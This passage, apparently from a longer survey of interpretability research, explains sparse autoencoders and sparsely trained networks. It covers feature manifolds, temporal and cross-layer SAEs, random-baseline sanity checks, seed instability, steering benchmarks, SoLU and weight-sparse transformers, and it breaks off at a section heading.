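Concepts that lie on curves have no single direction for an SAE to find. Bhalla and colleagues found curved shapes, or *manifolds*, in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

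An SAE could represent the days of the week, arranged in a circle, with a few latents shared by all seven days. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to reach any point on the circle with non-negative strengths. But a day halfway between two of these directions needs a strength of 1 on both, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty, while a separate latent for that day would add only 1. Sparsity therefore favours splitting the circle into seven latents that look unrelated, for much the same reason that it favours absorption.

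Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold.
- *Shattering*: different latents represent different parts, with little overlap.
- *Dilution*: many overlapping latents represent it, and no small group is sufficient.

One study tested TopK SAEs on artificial data that combined 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with many more, they diluted them.

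They then trained five types of SAE on Llama (ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. None captured the manifolds compactly, as adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A person inspecting one of these latents would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a continuous scale.

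The group of latents still contains the information about the manifold, so the researchers tried to recover the groups. They used an Ising model, which estimates whether each pair of latents tends to be active together or apart after accounting for the others. Latents for neighbouring parts of a curve may rarely be active together, so strong exclusion can be as informative as strong agreement. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing. Comparing the latents' dictionary directions did not reveal the groups. The researchers describe the method as a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

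### Meaning that changes slowly

The objectives above treat every token separately. But in ordinary text, the topic usually stays the same from one word to the next, while the grammatical role changes quickly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) builds this difference into training.

The dictionary has a "high-level" group with 20% of the latents and a "low-level" group with the rest. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the full dictionary has to reconstruct it too. A contrastive loss similar to InfoNCE then makes the high-level latents similar for adjacent tokens and different for tokens from other passages. No loss term requires the low-level latents to change quickly, but they have to represent whatever the high-level latents leave out.

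The SAEs have about 16,000 latents, 20 of them active on average. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. The change scores measure how abruptly latents change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations, so a lower score means smoother changes.

| Measure | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Change, first 20% of latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
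| Change, other latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Change, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The temporal loss hardly changed the latents' average smoothness. Instead, it sorted them into a smoother first group and a more changeable second group. Since the loss rewards smoothness in the first group, this result mainly shows that training worked.

Tests on labelled text are more informative about what the latents mean. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the latents to predict an exam question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAE did better than the other SAEs at predicting the subject and the question, and was no worse, or only slightly worse, at predicting part of speech. The improvement in predicting the question is less surprising, because the contrastive loss already rewards latents that distinguish passages. No part of the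 loss refers to subjects, so the improvement in predicting them is better evidence that slow latents carry meaning.

In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, replacing the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for individual questions. Pairing each token with a randomly chosen earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy by 11 points for individual questions but lowered it by 10 for parts of speech.

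The high-level latents were also better for steering. Across 30 features, they gave a better balance between expressing the chosen concept and keeping the text coherent. Steering with ordinary latents often made the model repeat particular words.

Some evidence suggests that language models have slow structure even without a temporal loss. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and found that the signal along a latent's direction remained in the model's hidden states after the token that activated it. Earlier activations also helped to reconstruct later states. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that standard SAEs implicitly assume that latents are independent over time, which conflicts with such patterns. Its alternative splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part that contains new information. This does not require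 any fixed group of latents to change slowly.

### Features that predict later layers and outputs

Reconstruction error weights every direction in activation space equally, but some directions may matter more than others to the rest of the network. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the next layer uses only the second number. Reconstructing the activation as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 1, about 1% of the activation's squared length, but removes everything the next layer uses. Reconstructing it as (5, 1) gives a squared error of 25 but leaves the next layer's output unchanged.

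*End-to-end SAEs* address this by also training latents to preserve the model's output. Other methods use the network's later layers. For example, a *transcoder* predicts the output of part of the network from its input, and a *crosscoder* learns latents shared by several layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains the latents at each layer to predict those at the next.

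Training has two stages. In the first, the sparse latents at each layer learn to predict the next layer's ordinary activations, with 64 latents active per token. In the second, only 32 are active, and training works backwards from the end of the network. The last set of latents learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities, the set before it learns to predict those latents, and so on back to the first layer. The theory is that a useful feature should have few, identifiable successors.

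Kaneko and colleagues compared the method with seven others on eight language models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters. To measure how concentrated the links between layers were, they calculated the share of each latent's total connection weight that went to its five strongest successors. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 55%, compared with 37% for crosscoders and 23% for ordinary SAEs. The training objective directly encourages concentrated links, so they treat the effects of interventions as the main evidence.

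They steered each model towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength so that every method changed the output probabilities by the same amount. The new method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task and was significantly better than every alternative in 12. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

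| Method | Shift in sentiment probability | Gain in truthfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| Crosscoders | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 |

The new method raised truthfulness accuracy by 0.498. These gains are very large for such a small model, but each was measured against a version of the model that already passed every layer through the sparse latents, so they do not show how much the intervention would improve the original model. Averaged over the eight models, the new latents preserved the output slightly better than end-to-end SAEs did (a KL divergence of 0.048 compared with 0.052). Removing the most active latents also changed the output more. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE, but less than half as long as for an end-to-end one.

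Training on later layers and outputs also makes it harder to test whether a latent matters. Bricken and colleagues trained only on reconstruction and sparsity, so they could use a latent's effect on the output as independent evidence that it mattered. Training on that effect removes the independence, as it did for some of Steerling-8B's metrics. Steering on separate tasks is still a useful check, but Kaneko and colleagues tested only sentiment and truthfulness in English, and did not ask people to judge whether the latents were easier to understand.

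## Testing sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) will find sparse latents in almost any data, and some of them will look meaningful. To check whether these latents reflect anything a network has learned, researchers randomise the network's weights, part of the SAE, its initialisation or the choice of latents, and see how the scores change. The most common scores often change little. Some newer tests separate learned latents from random ones, but many learned latents fail those tests too.

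### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

- One had random numbers in place of every weight, with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix.
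- Another had random weights but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- A third was the model as it stood before any training.
- As a control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

A language model then wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it. To score each description, the same model used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent.

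In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions' explained variance and other standard measures were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. This fits the earlier "Towards Monosemanticity", which found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

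The interpretability score also barely changed with the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE with four active latents per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its latents scored about as well.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with one simple measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent. This entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it stayed low. For example, one latent in a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over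 something. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random transformers have interpretable latents. One is that text is already sparse, and random layers preserve its sparsity. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a random layer doubles the first coordinate. The directions become (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87), but each input still activates as few features as before. An SAE could therefore find three sparse features in an untrained layer.

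The other possible reason is that random networks create sparse structure. When the researchers passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse features. The experiments give some support to both explanations but do not show which matters more in transformers.

According to a comment on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the automated description method partly explained them. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues respond that board games differ from language, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork does not have to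 be rare.

They also leave open the possibility that SAEs find something extra in trained models. A latent for "Stark" represents a real feature of the text, and the random model's activations contain that feature. The results show that a good average interpretability score can come from the data alone, so it is not evidence of what the network has learned.

### Synthetic data with known features

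*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing SAEs on artificial activations, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. The researchers drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. In the uniform setting, every feature was equally common. In the long-tailed setting, which is more like real data, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million.

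Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, both matching the true values in the data. The researchers compared the directions of latents and features using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows the share of features that had a similarity above 0.8 with at least one latent. The last column gives average similarities from SynthSAEBench, a separate synthetic test with correlated features, for SAEs with 20 and 100 active latents.

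| Architecture | Recovered, uniform | Recovered, long-tailed | Similarity on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 and 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.32 and 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 and 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 and 0.38 |

All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the long-tailed setting, even though one found about five times as many features as the others, so this score did not reflect how many features each SAE had found. The SAEs mostly found the most common features. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rest.

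In the uniform setting, the TopK SAE recovered the features almost perfectly, while the other three architectures failed at the same size. The features were therefore recoverable, and the finding that SAEs recover under 10% of them applies to those three training methods, not to SAEs in general.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active features leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. A better match between the SAE's assumptions and the data does not explain the result, because the number of active features varied, typically between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK allows for such variation while TopK does not.

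They suggest that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, because partly random TopK SAEs performed competitively on real activations. But the tests on real activations do not measure how many true features an SAE recovers, so they cannot show whether this is right. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that its advantage extends beyond independent features. It is still unknown whether TopK recovers the features of real language models.

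### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that limit what an SAE can learn:

- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's directions stay random, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

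They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the main summary, the full SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability against 0.87 for competitive baselines, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. Probing tests how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

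These comparisons do not all use the same baseline. Here are the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the full SAE on every measure. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across models and layers, full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that the baselines performed as well as the full SAEs.

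The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its latents can still align partially with features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the region that any latent can reach, but this rules out only close alignment. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 with the feature.

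A fairer test requires each latent to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, which limits its similarity to any feature orthogonal to that direction to about 0.31. Under this stricter limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These drops are small for such a tight restriction, so the main criticism of the metrics still holds.

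Part of the problem is how the metrics work. Probing picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and in a dictionary that large, some random latents will correlate with the concept by chance. On Llama, causal editing scores barely distinguished a fully trained SAE from a useless one. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed at the chance level of 0.50, yet it scored 0.49 for causal editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version.

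A possible defence of SAEs is that they represent concepts with groups of latents, which tests of single latents would miss. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the best five latents for each concept. The best baseline was still only 3–8% behind the full SAE, which they take as evidence against this defence. But in five of the six comparisons, the full SAE's lead was larger with five latents than with one, so the defence may be partly right.

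Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. They are right, because if a metric gives a learned dictionary and a mostly random one similar scores, a high score cannot show whether the learned features are real.

### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs find a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

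SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The synthetic tests might suggest the opposite, since TopK recovered the most true features there.

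The unmatched latents were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents appeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because they used a different model and different SAEs, and required only the decoder directions to match.

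Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns, with 39% of their descriptions mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

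Some instability may arise because SAEs can describe the same region of activation space in different ways. Suppose one SAE represents a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but the closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of different SAEs occupied similar subspaces, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions, so some overlap is unsurprising. Even if the subspaces are shared, the individual latents that people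 name and steer remain unstable.

More training data makes the latents more reproducible, but the usual scores do not show this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference BatchTopK SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B activations from 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the reference's, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

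Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will agree in the limit if training finds the best solutions and all the best solutions contain the same features. More data cannot make the second condition true, so if several dictionaries fit equally well, as in the example of the plane, SAEs can still disagree however much data they are trained on.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

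Two latents can have similar directions but respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared their effects on two image-processing networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer and recorded the change in the network's output, then did the same with its match from another SAE. The error for a pair was

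‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. For instance, a pair would barely pass if the second change was in the same direction as the first but half as large.

Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs of trained latents passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled these matches, or when Li matched trained latents with those of an SAE whose dictionary directions stayed random. Unlike the standard scores, this test clearly separates learned dictionaries from random ones.

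Those controls are easy to beat, though, because a random direction is unlikely to reproduce the effect of a particular learned one. Beating them shows that two SAEs found much the same feature, but not that the feature has a clear meaning. Li also wanted to check whether matched latents kept the same name, but the available image labels covered too few latents.

A simple rule based on directions predicted the outcome with errors on at most 3.4% of pairs. The rule required a similarity of at least 0.96 between the dictionary directions, much stricter than the 0.7 threshold in the earlier studies. Some latents that those studies counted as matches may therefore have different effects on the network. Agreement between seeds also does not prove that the network learned the feature, since two SAEs trained on a random transformer might both find a latent for "Stark".

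### Steering and other practical uses

SAEs could be useful even if their latents are not unique. *AxBench* (2025) tested this by comparing ways to steer a language model towards a chosen concept. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on its fluency, how well it followed the instruction and how well it included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Simple baselines beat SAEs, and prompting worked best.

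In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels made the SAEs look worse than they were. The original benchmark relied on a language model's descriptions of the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead ran Gemma 2 9B on question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange, which users tag by topic, and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. They kept only the latents that seemed likely to affect the output, then selected the best 50 latent-tag pairs. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all.

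With these changes, steering with SAEs came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. SAE steering still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because the model had been trained to follow instructions. They also describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

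The results show that some SAE latents have the effects their labels suggest. Filtering for latents likely to affect the output made only a modest difference, so choosing a latent whose activity matched a tag well was often enough. The comparison with LoRA is less certain because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, while the SAE scores came from popular Stack Exchange topics. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics, so they may have been easier.

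The new method also needs labelled data, and finding concepts without labels was one of the main attractions of SAEs. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, they roughly reproduced the benchmark's poor results. The criticism therefore still applies to SAEs as people commonly use them.

Other practical tests have also been discouraging. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. In the medical triage test described earlier, steering with an SAE changed none of the model's answers. SAEs can be useful for investigating a model, but prompting still works better for steering it towards a concept.

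### Random latents in a forecasting network

Interventions need a random comparison too, because changing almost any latent affects the output a little. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) makes this comparison in a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The data cover 45 trading sessions of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. The relevant financial quantities are known in advance, so it is easier to check what the latents represent.

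The standard analysis found five groups of concepts that were stable across seeds:

- *moneyness*, which describes how an option's agreed price compares with the fund's current price
- the current price itself
- interest rates
- the recent slope of implied volatility across options with different agreed prices, known as *skew*
- the recent curvature of that relationship

Linear models fitted to the SAE's latents could also predict four quantities, including skew, curvature and the current price, with an R² between 0.27 and 0.49 on new data.

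The researchers then changed one latent at a time and measured the effect on the forecast. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen latents. Latents for moneyness had 4.49 times as much effect as the random ones (p < 0.001). Latents in the other four groups had no more effect than random ones. Without the random comparison, any non-zero effect might have looked like evidence that the network used the concept.

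The test shows that a stable latent from which we can read a concept may have no more influence on the output than a random one. The paper goes slightly too far in concluding that the concepts an SAE encodes and the concepts a network uses are distinct populations. Changing moneyness and skew latents together had a larger interaction effect than changing random pairs (p = 0.030), so the network may use skew in combination with moneyness. The network could also spread a concept over several latents, each with a small effect.

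## Networks trained to be sparse, compared with ordinary ones

A sparse autoencoder can find latents that the network never uses. Training the network to be sparse avoids this problem because the sparse latents are part of the network itself. Researchers have done this by making neurons compete, setting most weights to zero, or letting only a few neurons in each layer be active. The resulting networks are easier to interpret than ordinary ones that predict equally well, but they often have to be much larger. In 2026, several groups found that ordinary language models are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed, which weakens the case for imposing sparsity.

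Most of this work concerns *transformers*, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token, and each layer adds to it. *Attention* layers copy information from earlier tokens. *MLP* layers work on one token at a time. They multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and multiply the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's *neurons*. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, as we would expect if the network stores features in superposition.

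### Softmax linear units

An ordinary MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function called SoLU, which makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a weight proportional to the exponential of its value, and the weights add up to 1. Here is the effect on a layer with four neurons:

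| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (2.0, 2.0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

A feature with its own neuron, as in the first row, passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread over two neurons loses at least half its strength, so training favors giving each feature its own neuron.

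Raters looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They quickly found a clear explanation for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models and 60% of those in SoLU models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a *LayerNorm*, which subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. But the LayerNorm also restores features that SoLU had suppressed. In the table, the first neuron's activation after SoLU is about ten times weaker in the last row than in the first, so a rater who looks only at strong activations would miss the weaker one. After the LayerNorm, the two activations are much closer, at 1 and 1.7.

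The raters saw the activations before the LayerNorm. The softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, which changes those activations but not the model's output, because the LayerNorm cancels the division. Some of the apparent sparsity therefore existed only in the activations the raters saw. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others, but they still consider it a net gain.

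### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between latents instead. Most of the weights in their models, which were trained at OpenAI on Python code, are zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero.

After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. For example, if a row of four weights may keep two, (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). They start with all the weights and usually reduce the number they keep over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it is kept again if an update makes it large enough. The models also have a milder limit on activations, about a quarter of which can be nonzero.

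With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries, or *channels*, of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere. The constraint therefore assumes that each step of the computation involves few variables, whereas an SAE assumes only that few features are active at once.

To see whether the models had become simpler, the researchers looked for *circuits*, the parts of a network that perform a particular task. A circuit consists of *nodes*, such as neurons and channels, and *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect them. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or double quote.

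For each task, they trained a switch for every node, using a loss that combines task error with the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

### A circuit that closes strings

The quote task has one of the simplest circuits. It relies on an attention head, a part of an attention layer that copies one kind of information. The head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, then averages the earlier tokens' *values*, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. The circuit works as follows:

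1. At the opening quote, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its value.
4. A positive result makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative result makes it predict a single one.

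Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The softmax gives the quote a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 0.94. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and its attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without first choosing a task. However, some nodes in their circuits also respond to other things in ordinary code.

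A more complicated circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. If the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens.

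The complete model did make this mistake on long nested lists. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by adding a code comment with extra opening brackets. These successful predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because training did not reward the model for failing in ways that the circuit explains. Dense models of similar ability, whose weights are mostly nonzero, also failed on long lists, so the weakness was not unique to sparse models.

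The bracket circuit is much less isolated than the quote circuit. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out components with another 1,217 edges. The researchers chose three circuits to study in detail because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Smaller circuits at a high cost

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Keeping only the circuit for a task preserved performance on that task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

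Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by counting edges, which gives sparse models an advantage. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with a tenth of the connections has about 10, even if its neurons are no easier to understand. Part of the 16-fold reduction in circuit size therefore follows directly from the sparsity constraint.

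Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that graphics processors multiply full matrices efficiently but are poor at skipping zeros scattered through a matrix. For a network of fixed size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens predictions. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think this kind of model is unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

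They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate between the sparse model's activations and a dense model's before every layer. The loss rewards accurate translation in both directions, and good predictions when a calculation begins in one model and finishes in the other.

In one test, the dense model read code containing a double-quoted string. The researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, then used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

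These results show that a readable variable in the sparse model can identify a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its latents, so the choice of latents still depends partly on training. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

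### Sparse layers in a small language model

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than the number of weights. Each MLP layer keeps only its K most active neurons and sets the rest to zero, as a TopK SAE does with its latents. All three researchers had worked on the tests of SAEs against random baselines, where the true features of a real language model were unknown. Their new model provides known latents to test against.

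The main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and 8 neurons in each layer can be active for a token. The researchers trained it on simple children's stories. They scored 100 neurons per model using automated descriptions, much as Heap and colleagues did for SAE latents, and averaged the scores.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, small | 256 | 0.565 |
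| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model with the same number of neurons scored only 0.667, so width alone explains little of the improvement. The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons in the sparse model and found a specific concept for each. One responded to verbs about planning, one to the moral at the end of a story, and one to loud sounds.

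The comparison does not include a sparse network with random weights. This omission matters because Heap and colleagues often found similar scores for trained and random transformers. A random layer that activates only 8 of its 8,192 neurons might also have neurons specific to a few words.

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons alone retained 95% of that probability, and removing those neurons from the full model cut it to about a fifth. One of the neurons represented hunger, and forcing its activation strongly negative made words for eating much less likely and words such as "spin" and "point" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that retained 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12.

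Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities, and fitted a formula to their loss on new stories:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Matching a dense model takes a larger increase in neurons, since the main sparse model needed eight times as many for the same loss. The researchers hope the same trade-off can hold for larger models. But their formula comes from small networks trained on children's stories, and in the widest, sparsest model about 23% of the neurons almost never activated.

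### Using the sparse model as a known answer

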